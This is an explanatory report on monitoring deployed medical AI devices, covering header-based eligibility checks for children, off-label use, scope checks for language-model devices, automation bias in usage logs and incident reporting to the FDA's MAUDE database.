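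Each rule can return "pass", "fail" or "unknown", and the device runs only if every rule passes. The hospital has to decide what to do with "unknown". Treating it as a pass lets unsuitable cases through, but treating it as a fail withholds the device from patients it was meant for. If the patient's age is missing, the software can look it up in the patient register before deciding.

A device's result can still be correct when its use breaks a rule. A limit on slice thickness, for example, mainly marks the range for which the maker has evidence. For Annalise Enterprise, another brain-CT triage tool, Innolitics (2026), a website that summarises FDA records, reports an AUROC of 0.952 for slices up to 1.5 mm thick and 0.933 for slices between 1.5 and 5.0 mm. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true difference could be close to zero. For a different head-CT tool, Innolitics reports no significant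 difference in performance by slice thickness, number of detector rows or scanner maker.

### Three cases

Suppose a hospital applies these rules to three patients, all scanned in horizontal slices on a 128-slice machine after sudden symptoms or an injury.

| | Woman, 71, after a fall | Boy, 11, after a bicycle accident | Man, 54, with sudden weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Pass | Fail | Pass |
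| Body part | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Contrast field | Blank: pass | Blank: pass | Blank: pass |
| Slice thickness | 2.5 mm: pass | 1.25 mm: pass | 1.0 mm: pass |
| Device runs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right decision? | Yes | Yes | No |

The man had received contrast agent to show his arteries, but nobody filled in the contrast field, and the order still had the code for a plain scan. Every rule relies on these records, so the scan passes. Fresh blood and contrast agent both look bright on CT, so the device could mistake a vessel for a haemorrhage.

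In the boy's case, by contrast, the rule works, but his safety now depends on whether the staff know that the device has not analyzed his scan.

### Wrong headers and missing information

Some header errors come from the software that reads the field. DICOM stores a patient's age as three digits and a letter, so "018M" means 18 months. A program that drops the letter can read this as 18 years and accept a toddler as an adult. A program that calculates age from today's date instead of the scan date will accept childhood scans of people who are now adults. Other errors begin at registration. A hospital may enter an unconscious patient under a temporary name with a made-up birth date, so a teenager may be recorded as 40.

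When most patients are adults, the same error rate affects many more adults than children. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head CTs a year, 500 of them of children, and 1% of the recorded ages put the patient on the wrong side of the device's age limit. The device will mistakenly run on 5 children and skip 95 adults. A hospital can estimate its own error rate by comparing a sample of headers with the patient register, but this misses errors that were copied from the register into the header.

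The reason for the examination is harder to check because it is usually free text. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a study by Carella and colleagues in which 24.7% of 462 CT requests had ambiguous or incomplete data. More than 43% of headache requests lacked enough clinical information. Many requests contained little more than a note that a neurology specialist had asked for the scan. A rule that requires a stated reason would return "unknown" for a large share of such requests, and software that guesses the reason from a few words would add errors.

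Some conditions of use depend on information that is never entered in a structured record. Certain brain-CT triage tools are only for scans taken within 24 hours of the first acute symptoms, or of when the patient was last known to be well. That time may be recorded only in a doctor's notes. A label can also exclude a particular kind of bleeding, which no rule can check in advance because the diagnosis isn't known yet.

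The header can also be correct when a doctor uses a tool for the wrong task. The second head-CT tool that Innolitics summarises is not meant for ruling out a haemorrhage, so a doctor who takes the absence of an alert as proof of no bleeding is using it for the wrong task. Only records of what the doctor did afterwards could reveal this.

### When the label leaves the age open

Rules for detecting improper use are only as clear as the device's label, and labels change, so each set of rules has to match the installed version. The FDA cleared an earlier version of BriefCase in August 2018. According to Innolitics, its intended use was the analysis of "non-enhanced head CT images", with no age stated, and the listed age range was "All". The 2022 version is for patients aged 18 and over. If a hospital using that version had written its rules from the 2018 wording, they would not have flagged an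 11-year-old's scan.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) set up a working group on children and AI in 2022. In its memorandum *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022), the group stated that every imaging triage algorithm the FDA had cleared was for adults only. The 2018 wording for BriefCase is hard to reconcile with that, unless another part of the record limits the age. If specialists and official records can give different impressions of which ages a device is cleared for, a hospital's IT department is unlikely to judge this more reliably.

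Labels often don't make clear whether a device is suitable for children. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for UK hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), cites a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues that found suitability for children unclear in 41% of radiology AI devices. Laborie and colleagues, probably citing the same review, report that only 4 of 213 devices had clear labels for use in children and that most had missing or unclear information. Both figures can be correct if the 41% excludes devices whose documents don't mention children.

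The share of devices that are for children also depends on who counts as a child. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, the review by Zapotoczny and colleagues, puts it at 4.4%, based only on devices for ages 0 to 17. Counting all 116 devices whose indications include patients under 22 would raise it to about 12%. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* cites a different analysis that puts it at 17% of 876 devices. Of the 116 devices in the first review, 74 are specifically for people aged 18 or over, so a monitor that relied on a "paediatric" tag could send a seven-year-old to a device meant for people aged 18 to 21.

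A device may be labelled for use in children without having been tested in them. Laborie and colleagues report that among 149 devices with paediatric labels in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children, 22 had data from adults only, and there was no information for the other 99. A rule that only checks a patient's age against the label would allow any of the 149 to be used on a child.

Hospitals can rarely look up who took part in the maker's study of a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that participants' demographics were reported for only 31 of 691 devices (4.5%). *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* advises doctors to read the indications for use and the public summary in the FDA's database, and otherwise to consult the manual or ask the vendor. The Royal College of Radiologists wants hospitals to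 get explicit written confirmation of the population for which the vendor has trained and validated the device.

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several professional societies, proposes safety ratings for use in children, modelled partly on the age ratings of films and video games. A rating in a fixed format would be easy to turn into a software rule, which would work even when staff have not read the device's instructions for use. The ACR reports that Wald and Kunst have often seen cases where these instructions never reach the emergency or imaging staff who work with the device.

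### Inferring age or view from the image

A detector can estimate the patient's age, the body part or the view from the image itself instead of relying on the header. Body part and view are easier to estimate than age, because knees and heads look very different, as do side and frontal views of the chest. Such a detector could have caught the contrast agent in the 54-year-old man's scan if it had been trained on scans with and without contrast.

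Age changes gradually, so a detector's errors concentrate around the age limit. Suppose the limit is 18 and the detector's estimates are Gaussian around the true age with a standard deviation of two years. It will almost never mistake a nine-year-old for an adult, but it will accept 31% of patients who are exactly 17 and reject 31% of those who are exactly 19. Using a correct birth date avoids both errors. The detector may also respond to the source of the images instead of the patient's age, as the gate that Zamzmi and colleagues tested may have done.

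However, a patient's age is only a rough guide to whether the device will work. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* trained research models on four collections of adult chest X-rays to recognise enlarged hearts, then tested them on healthy children. Below the age of 11, false positives rose steadily as age fell (correlation −0.93), whichever collection the model was trained on. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the children's images did not solve the problem, which suggests that anatomy is the likelier cause. A detector that responds to anatomy could track this gradual loss of accuracy better than a single age limit, but it can't enforce the label, which is based on age.

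The two methods work best as a check on each other. In the hospital with 10,000 head CTs, an age detector could flag most of the 5 children whose headers recorded them as adults and many of the 95 adults whom the rule wrongly excluded. Staff would only have to review cases where the recorded and estimated ages clearly differ, such as 40 and 8, though they would still miss a 17-year-old with the wrong birth date.

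### A correct exclusion can still harm the child

The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance includes a case in which a busy general hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the radiologist's list. A child with a brain haemorrhage has a scan. The tool is not for children, so it does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but doesn't alert anyone, assuming the tool will. Adults and children share one reading list, and the radiologist finds the scan several hours later.

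The College labels the case hypothetical but, in the same appendix, also calls it an anonymised clinical example. It cites the ACR's memorandum as a public warning about a tool that failed to detect a haemorrhage in a child. But the ACR calls its example a "case scenario", so the memorandum is weak evidence that this happened to a real patient. The closest evidence of a real event is a second-hand account by Sammer (2022), who chaired the ACR's working group. In *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, she mentions at least a couple of instances in which staff took the absence of an alert to mean that the AI had found nothing abnormal, when it had never run on the children's scans. She does not name the hospitals or say whether any child was harmed.

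A child can wait longer for a scan to be read even if everyone understands the tool. According to Innolitics, one brain-CT triage product never lowers a scan's existing priority. But suppose a child's scan is eighth in the queue and each scan takes ten minutes to read, so the child waits 70 minutes. If the tool flags five adult scans further back and they move ahead, the child waits 120 minutes, even though the software hasn't changed the priority of the child's scan.

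Many hospitals could end up using AI tools meant for adults on children. ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022) cites a study in which just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place at children's hospitals. The rest took place at sites more likely to run adult tools.

The hospital in the College's case kept the tool for adults and changed its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list, abnormal or not. Adults wait a little longer, but the change doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The College also suggests that radiographers alert radiologists directly to critical findings. ACR's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* advises hospitals to check whether radiologists and technologists know that the AI does not run on children, and whether children's results take longer when the AI triages only adults.

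A monitor can show "not analysed: patient under 18" where staff would otherwise see a blank, and it can compare children's waiting times before and after the hospital installs the device. An eligibility check that only counts the children it excluded would record the College's case as a success.

### When off-label use is a considered choice

A flag for use outside the label doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) explains that US clinicians may use a device off-label once the FDA has authorised it. When they do so with children, it is usually because nothing else exists. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of paediatric products to scarce open image collections, too few specialists to label the images, stricter research rules and a smaller market.

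Sometimes evidence supports a doctor's choice to use a tool on a patient outside its intended group. *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study by Cavallo, Sammer and colleagues, who ran BriefCase on 1,996 head CTs of children. The tool had a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 94.7% and a positive predictive value of 62.5%. These figures imply that it found about 161 of the roughly 171 scans that showed a haemorrhage and raised about 97 false alarms. A doctor who knows these results has a reasonable case for wanting alerts for a 12-year-old.

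The preprint *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* states that the patients were aged 6 to 17, so the results don't show how well the algorithm works in toddlers. The study was also retrospective, so it can't show whether children would have received treatment sooner. In the interview with Hall, Sammer asks how extending the tool to six-year-olds would affect the patients who still get no triage. Moving the age limit from 18 to 6 would put a four-year-old behind older children as well as adults in the queue.

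Opinions differ on how much freedom doctors should have to use AI off-label. According to the 2024 law review article, clinicians are not specialists in AI and may be unable to make fully informed decisions about such use. The ACR holds that AI for children should be designed for children and shown to work in them, which would rule out most current tools. The Royal College of Radiologists would either avoid tools not validated in children or put them under rigorous local oversight and audit. Whitney and colleagues, writing on the ethics of off-label imaging AI, warn that a complete ban could lose real benefits, and they want makers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to share responsibility for setting the limits.

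The College's position is the most workable for monitoring because it allows exceptions but leaves a record of them. A hospital could approve BriefCase for ages 6 to 17 after a silent trial on its own scans, name the person responsible, and have the software count these cases separately. Flagged cases covered by an approval need only an occasional audit. If the monitor finds 300 children a month and no approval, the most likely cause is a router setting. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* links the risk of off-label use to inconsistent labelling. When labelling is inconsistent, the doctor may not know that the use is off-label.

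### Scope checks for devices based on language models

A device that answers questions in ordinary language has no header identifying the task, so the check has to examine the request itself. Regulators have authorised far fewer such devices than imaging tools, and the FDA's list had none based on generative AI when The Medical Futurist counted. The Royal College of Radiologists leaves language-model tools out of its monitoring guidance but cites an overview of South Korean guidelines for approving them as medical devices.

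An authorised device has an intended use, so a tester can detect improper use by checking whether a request falls within it. A general chatbot has no medical label to check a request against, even when someone asks it about chest pain. Its refusals follow the company's own policy. Its refusal rate does not apply to a medical device built on the same model, because the device has its own instructions, filters and patients.

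A check for use on the wrong patient or for the wrong task needs at least three outcomes: answer, decline or escalate. For example, a hypothetical device might explain discharge instructions to adults after hip surgery. It can answer "When can I shower?", which is in scope. It should decline "Can my daughter take my leftover painkillers?", which concerns the wrong patient and the wrong task. "My calf is swollen and I can't catch my breath" may describe a blood clot that has reached the lungs, so the device should tell the patient to call an ambulance, because a plain refusal would be dangerous.

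Developers can put the check in several places. Before the conversation starts, ordinary rules can confirm from the patient's record that the patient is an adult who has had hip surgery. A classifier can then sort each message before it reaches the language model, and a second classifier can check the draft answer, which catches cases where a harmless question led to advice outside the label. Both classifiers also need the earlier messages, because a question like "How many is too many?" could be about stairs or tablets.

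Two error rates measure how well such a check works. The missed-refusal rate is the share of out-of-scope requests that the device answers, and the needless-refusal rate is the share of in-scope requests that it declines. Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests are out of scope, the missed-refusal rate is 10%, and the needless-refusal rate is 3%. The device correctly declines 270 requests and answers 30 that it should have declined, but it also declines 291 that it should have answered. More than half of its refusals are needless, and patients whose questions are declined may take them to a general chatbot.

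In a mental-health tool, the most important check looks for signs that the user may be about to attempt suicide or is in other immediate danger. If it finds any, the tool has to stop its normal exercise, show emergency contacts and, if the service has staff for it, bring in a person. A list of alarming words is easy to build, but it will flag "this headache is killing me" and miss someone who writes that they have given away their dog and feel calm at last. A classifier trained on whole conversations can use the context of a message. Testers should try it with slang, spelling mistakes, other languages and long conversations in which the danger emerges slowly.

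Crises are rare, so most alarms are false here too. If 50 of 10,000 users are in crisis in a given week, a check with 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 2% of users would find 45 and miss 5, while interrupting 199 people who are not in danger. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% per message can interrupt more people than a rate of 2% per user, because a user who sends 20 messages has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

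Needless interruptions are easy to count, because users complain or carry on as before. The 5 missed users are much harder to find, because somebody in danger may close the app and leave a log that looks the same as that of a user who felt better. To estimate the miss rate, clinicians have to read a random sample of the conversations that the check did not flag. With 5 missed crises among the 9,756 unflagged users, a weekly sample of 1,000 would contain about one missed crisis every two weeks.

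## Can usage records reveal over-reliance, neglect or other misuse?

Usage logs can show that a doctor approves whatever a device suggests or never looks at its results. Researchers call the first habit automation bias. Either pattern can also have an innocent cause.

| Signal in the log | Possible misuse | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every output accepted | Doctor has stopped checking | Device is accurate |
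| Most outputs overridden | Doctor ignores the device | Device raises many false alarms |
| Very short time before accepting | Doctor did not look at the image | Easy case |
| Output never opened | Neglect | Result arrived too late |
| Patient sent home before the required review | Doctor relied on an unchecked result | Doctor read the image personally |
| One user or shift differs from the rest | Poor practice | Different mix of cases |

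### What the signals look like in daily use

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists in German breast screening who could choose, for each examination, whether to use a program called Vara MG. The paper lists the program's maker, Vara, among its affiliations. The program tags some examinations as normal before anyone reads them. It also has a "safety net" that raises an alert if a radiologist marks an examination as normal but the program rates it highly suspicious.

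Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the program. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected 1,156, an override rate of 52%. Nobody yet knows how many rejections were right, because missed cancers may take two or three years to appear. If cancer were as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, the radiologists would have dismissed about 219 cancers. The number would be far smaller if they judged the alerts well, but the override rate would still be 52%.

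Reading times are just as hard to interpret. The median was 16 seconds for examinations the program had tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert. Normal examinations are quicker to read, so the gap doesn't show that radiologists had stopped checking them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, although a second reader who was not using the program may have caught some of them.

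Studies differ on whether AI makes reading chest X-rays faster. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 images, with AI results visible for two months and hidden for two. When the AI found nothing, they took 10.8 seconds on average with its result and 13.1 without. When it found something, reading times did not clearly differ. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* reports that the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after a health-screening service introduced Lunit's software. The recorded time was missing or unreliable for 7.5% of cases. With such mixed results, a fixed minimum reading time would be hard to defend, and comparing readers with their own usual times on similar cases makes more sense.

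A log can also miss work done in other software. Some of the German radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. A log from Vara's viewer alone would contain too many easy cases, which would probably make agreement look higher than it was.

Clinicians may leave results unopened because the system is slow. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* found that results from a fracture-detection tool reached an emergency department eight minutes late on average, and suggests that this delay may be the main barrier to using it. False alarms are another reason for neglect. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 22 of 65 radiologists agreed that the time spent on false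 alarms outweighed the tool's benefits.

Records can show that a doctor used an AI result early if the patient was discharged before the radiologist's report. A doctor interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* liked being able to discharge patients much faster when the AI had marked a clearly normal X-ray as normal. Whether that is improper depends on the device's instructions and on whether the doctor also looked at the image.

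Users differ widely in how often they accept AI suggestions, even when they do the same work. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a small trial in which three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the AI's suggestions for report text. These rates alone can't show whether the third radiologist was too sceptical or the other two too trusting.

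### Two hospitals with 98% agreement

If readers accept every correct output, the agreement rate depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, e, and the share of those wrong outputs that readers accept, a:

agreement = (1 − e) + e × a

Very different departments can therefore have the same rate.

| Per 1,000 cases | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that readers correct | 20 | 20 |
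| Wrong outputs that readers accept | 0 | 80 |
| Agreement | 98% | 98% |

Hospital A has an accurate device and careful readers. At hospital B, 80 errors reach the final reports. A rise in agreement between readers and the device over time is also hard to interpret, because the maker may have improved the device or the readers may have become more skilled.

### Planted cases

The most direct test for over-reliance is to plant cases whose diagnosis the hospital already knows and show readers a wrong output for each. With 20 such cases at each hospital, readers at hospital A would accept almost none of the wrong outputs, while readers at hospital B would accept about 16.

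An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly wrong AI suggestions can sway radiologists. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, these figures don't show how often radiologists accept AI errors in practice.

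Asking staff how much they trust a device is no substitute for examining usage records. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

Planted cases take up reading time, and someone has to prepare convincing ones and keep false results out of real patients' records. They also accumulate slowly. A reader who sees 50 cases a day, one in 100 of them planted, needs 40 working days to read 20 planted cases. Even then, if the reader accepts 16 of the 20, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

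### A first reading without AI

The software can instead hide the device's result until the reader has recorded an answer. At hospital A, these first answers would match the device in 98% of cases. At hospital B, they would match in about 90% if the readers are accurate on their own, and agreement would rise to 98% after the readers saw the result. Hospital B's log would then contain 80 changed answers per 1,000 cases.

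When a radiologist changes their mind, the new reading may be better, as it was for the 204 cancers in the German study, so someone still has to establish the diagnosis in the changed cases. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they already form their own view before consulting the AI. Software that withholds the AI result until they record that view can confirm this.

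The main drawback of showing AI results only after a first reading is the extra time. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, several studies of software that marks possible abnormalities found that reading takes longer this way. A hospital could limit the extra time by hiding the result until after the first reading in only a random 5% of cases, provided that a delay in those cases is safe.

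### Review of disagreements

Reviewing the cases in which the reader and the device disagree shows which was right, so it can distinguish justified overrides from neglect. But it gives the same result at the two hospitals, because each has 20 disagreements per 1,000 cases and the device is wrong in all of them.

The example audit in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance has this weakness. It counts a case as a true positive or true negative whenever the device and the report agree. In live use, it would therefore count hospital B's 80 accepted errors as correct answers. A reviewer also needs to check a random sample of agreements. In a sample of 50 from hospital B, about four would be wrong, and the chance of finding none is about 1.4%. Reviewing 20 disagreements and 50 agreements at five minutes each would take an expert almost six hours.

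The College also recommends an earlier phase in which clinicians can't see the device's results, so that the whole department first reads without AI. At hospital B, disagreement would be about 10% in this phase and 2% after the device went live. A drop of that size would justify a closer look.

The same phase provides a baseline for detecting neglect. The College defines the enhanced detection rate as the number of confirmed cases that the device found and the original reports missed, divided by all confirmed cases. For example, if there are 50 confirmed cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the device flagged 4 that the reports missed, the rate is 8%. If the rate is still 8% after staff can see the flags, they are probably overlooking or dismissing them.

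### How many cases does an audit need?

In the College's illustration, disagreement about pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, which could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. The College doesn't say how many cases each audit should include. For two audits of equal size, the standard formula is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

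Here p₁ is 0.03, p₂ is 0.08 and p̄ is their average, 0.055. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. The first term in the brackets is 0.632 and the second is 0.270, so

n = 0.902² / 0.05² ≈ 325

Each audit therefore needs about 325 cases. About 10 of these would be disagreements in the first audit, and about 26 in the second. With 100 cases per audit, the chance of detecting the same change is about one in three.

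How long it takes to collect 325 cases depends on what counts as a case. A department that takes 500 chest X-rays a day has enough within a day if every image counts, but needs 65 days if only images with a pneumothorax count and 1 in 100 has one.

Over-reliance is hard to detect because it lowers the rate at which readers disagree with the device, which may already be low. Detecting a fall in that rate from 3% to 1% takes about 770 cases per audit. To monitor readers separately, a hospital would need that many cases from each reader.

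### The UK regulator's test of FAMOS

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), a dashboard from the company Newton's Tree that uses some of these signals (*AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). FAMOS tracks the quality of the input data, the device's outputs and how often staff agree with them. The product description, *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, gives rising agreement as a sign of automation bias.

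Newton's Tree recruited four readers at each of two sites to read chest X-rays alongside programs from Qure.ai and Annalise. The study was retrospective, and its results come from an interim analysis. The plan was to include almost 3,000 patients, but the report's summary mentions only 180 reviewed reports.

| | Leeds | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Three radiographers with over 10 years' experience, one trainee radiologist | Four trainee radiologists |
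| Reading hours | 9am to 5pm | Irregular, including nights and early mornings |
| Agreement with AI over time | Roughly stable | Rose |

MHRA's case study says that the Glasgow results "may suggest" a susceptibility to automation bias, but the summary of the same report states that the pilot identified a pattern of over-reliance, with fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience as contributing factors. The trial can't support that claim, because the sites differed in both experience and working hours. The trainees may also have become better at reading X-rays, which would bring their readings closer to those of an accurate device. The case study also notes that a single reader could account for the trend.

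The small sample adds to the doubt. If each of the two sites had 45 early and 45 late reports, agreement that started at 70% at one site would have to rise to about 92% to have an 80% chance of being detected. The case study doesn't give agreement rates or the rate at which readers accepted wrong outputs. It also doesn't count false alarms, so the trial gives no estimate of how often FAMOS would wrongly suggest over-reliance.

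The trial gives better evidence that a hospital can collect and display such data quickly. In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, the chief executive of Newton's Tree writes that the figures appeared within 20 seconds of the AI's output. FAMOS also picked out images that were unusual, mostly because of jewellery, the patient's position or the direction of the view.

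A second report, MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, records a discussion among experts on 4 March 2025, so it contains opinions about FAMOS, not observations of readers. It acknowledges that agreement is only a proxy for automation bias and doesn't show whether a result is right or wrong. Participants noted that the dashboard might miss a change confined to one group of patients, because it doesn't include demographic data.

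The workshop also discussed thresholds, giving a 5% deviation as an example of a change that should prompt an investigation. On small samples, that threshold would cause many false alarms. If the underlying disagreement rate stays at 10%, two audits of 100 cases each will differ by at least five percentage points about 29% of the time. Participants also suggested a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, which would at least make false alarms less disruptive.

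### False meals in automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery systems, not all of which use a trained model, raise the same problem outside imaging. They adjust an insulin pump using glucose readings from a sensor, but the user still enters the carbohydrate in each meal. Some users enter carbohydrate they have not eaten to get more insulin. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman with an open-source system explains that such "fake carbs" make it react more aggressively.

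*Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* compared pump entries with food diaries. After six months in automatic mode, users entered an average of 230 g of carbohydrate a day into the pump but wrote down 184 g in their diaries. False entries could explain the gap, but so could incomplete diaries. Before automatic mode, users entered less than they wrote down (119 g and 187 g), although the paper reports that this difference was not statistically significant.

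A false entry may even follow medical advice. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a statement by Italian specialist societies, suggests that SmartGuard users enter 10–70% more carbohydrate than they plan to eat, to get around the system's automatic dose reduction, but warns Control-IQ users against relying on fake carbohydrates. Monitoring would therefore need to account for which system the patient uses and what the clinic advised. It could also check whether glucose rose after the supposed meal, though a well-judged insulin dose can keep the rise small even after a real meal.

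### Flagging unusual clinical decisions

Software can also compare each decision with what doctors usually do for similar patients. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested this on records of heart-surgery patients from 2002 to 2006. They studied orders for drugs and laboratory tests, not the use of AI devices. For a patient in state x and a decision y, the score is

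anomaly = 1 − P(y | x)

If 95% of similar patients receive a drug, leaving it out scores 0.95. The software computes this score for the patient's state before the decision and again a day later. It uses the lower of the two scores, so it raises an alert only if the decision is unusual at both times.

Fifteen doctors, in groups of three, reviewed 222 alerts. An alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful. The share of true alerts rose from 25% among the lowest-scoring alerts to 66% among the highest-scoring. Overall, 55% counted as true, but this share would probably be lower in routine use because the team had chosen more high-scoring alerts for review. Doctors often disagreed about which alerts were useful. The review was also retrospective, so it couldn't show whether busy staff would act on the alerts, and it didn't estimate how many errors the software missed.

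One false alert recommended heparin, a drug that prevents clots, for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding. The surgery and the bleeding were recorded only in the written notes. A monitor of device use could similarly flag a justified override if the doctor's reason for it is only in free text. In a department where almost everyone accepts the device's errors, a doctor who corrects them would also stand out as unusual.

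### Should a hospital monitor individual readers?

Readers have good reasons to object to this kind of surveillance. Agreement and speed are poor measures of care, and some readers get harder cases than others. If a hospital tests 20 equally careful readers at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that it will flag at least one. Readers can also lower a high agreement rate that attracts attention by overriding a few correct outputs, which is bad for patients. If agreement rises on every night shift, the hospital should check its rota before blaming individual readers.

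Averages can hide one reader's over-reliance on the device. If nine of ten readers accept 10% of the device's errors and the tenth accepts all of them, the department's average is 19%. MHRA therefore recommends looking at individual data for unusual patterns. In FAMOS, the hospital can examine its data in detail, while makers and oversight bodies see only combined or anonymised trends. Workshop participants suggested that local clinical managers could handle alerts about agreement.

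That arrangement is fair if the hospital tells staff in advance who will see the data and why. Readers should see their own figures first, and a colleague should review the images before anyone concludes that a reader has been careless. An agreement rate or a reading time alone should never be grounds for discipline.

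## How much failure and misuse reaches incident reports and recalls?

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) is the main US record of problems with released devices. It received more than two million reports in 2021, but few concern AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) could link only 943 MAUDE reports from 2010–2023 to AI devices.

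### From a wrong output to a report

Before a problem appears in MAUDE, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the device and file a report. US law requires makers and hospitals to report certain events, but individual doctors and patients choose whether to. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, problems with medical devices in general go unreported because staff may not realise that a device played a part or may not know how to report it, and because many workplaces have a culture of not reporting. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* calls MedWatch, the FDA's channel for voluntary reports, "rather clunky and outdated".

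The losses at each step between an error and a report multiply. Suppose a device gives 1,000 wrong outputs. If staff notice 20% of them, connect half of those with the device and report a tenth of the ones they connect, MAUDE receives 10 reports.

Someone has to question a wrong output before it can be reported. At hospital B in the earlier example, readers corrected 20 wrong outputs and accepted 80. Only the 20 could prompt an immediate report, and in those cases the reader had already prevented the harm. A few of the 80 may be discovered when a patient returns with more advanced disease, but by then the doctor may blame the original reading rather than the device.

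Some failures can't be seen in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but a report about one patient would not reveal this. Doctors may also ignore a device they find useless and not report it.

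Even an attentive hospital may have nothing to compare its results with. Only 166 (24%) of the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared by July 2023 had a sensitivity listed in their public summaries, and 323 (47%) had no stated study design. Staff who notice three missed haemorrhages in a month can't easily tell whether that is more than the maker expected.

### Inputs, algorithms and use in 266 reports

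*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on 25 machine-learning devices, dated January 2015 to October 2021. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. Makers filed 241, hospitals or other facilities filed 11, and 14 were voluntary. Two reviewers independently classified the main cause in each report, then agreed on a category.

| Main cause | Reports | Share |
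|---|---|---|
| Input: device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| Input: device captured faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| Algorithm error | 25 | 9% |
| Other software or output problem | 4 | 2% |
| User's error in settings, positioning or another task | 11 | 4% |
| Contraindicated use | 7 | 3% |

The published counts for these categories add up to 265. The reviewers put the first four under device problems and the last two under use problems. Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 reports of use problems (56%) and 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13%). The published figures don't separate the 33 into input problems and algorithm problems.

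Most of the 203 input reports in the first row describe mechanical faults, such as scanner arms that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped halfway. Only the 15 reports of faulty data, which include images with artefacts or missing edges, resemble the problems that an input gate is meant to detect. A single mammography model accounts for 184 of all 266 reports. If none of those 184 concerned an algorithm, algorithm errors make up about 30% of the reports on the other devices.

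The higher rate of harm also doesn't prove that misuse is more dangerous than malfunction, because the reporting rules could produce part of the difference. Makers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they may never hear about a user's harmless mistake.

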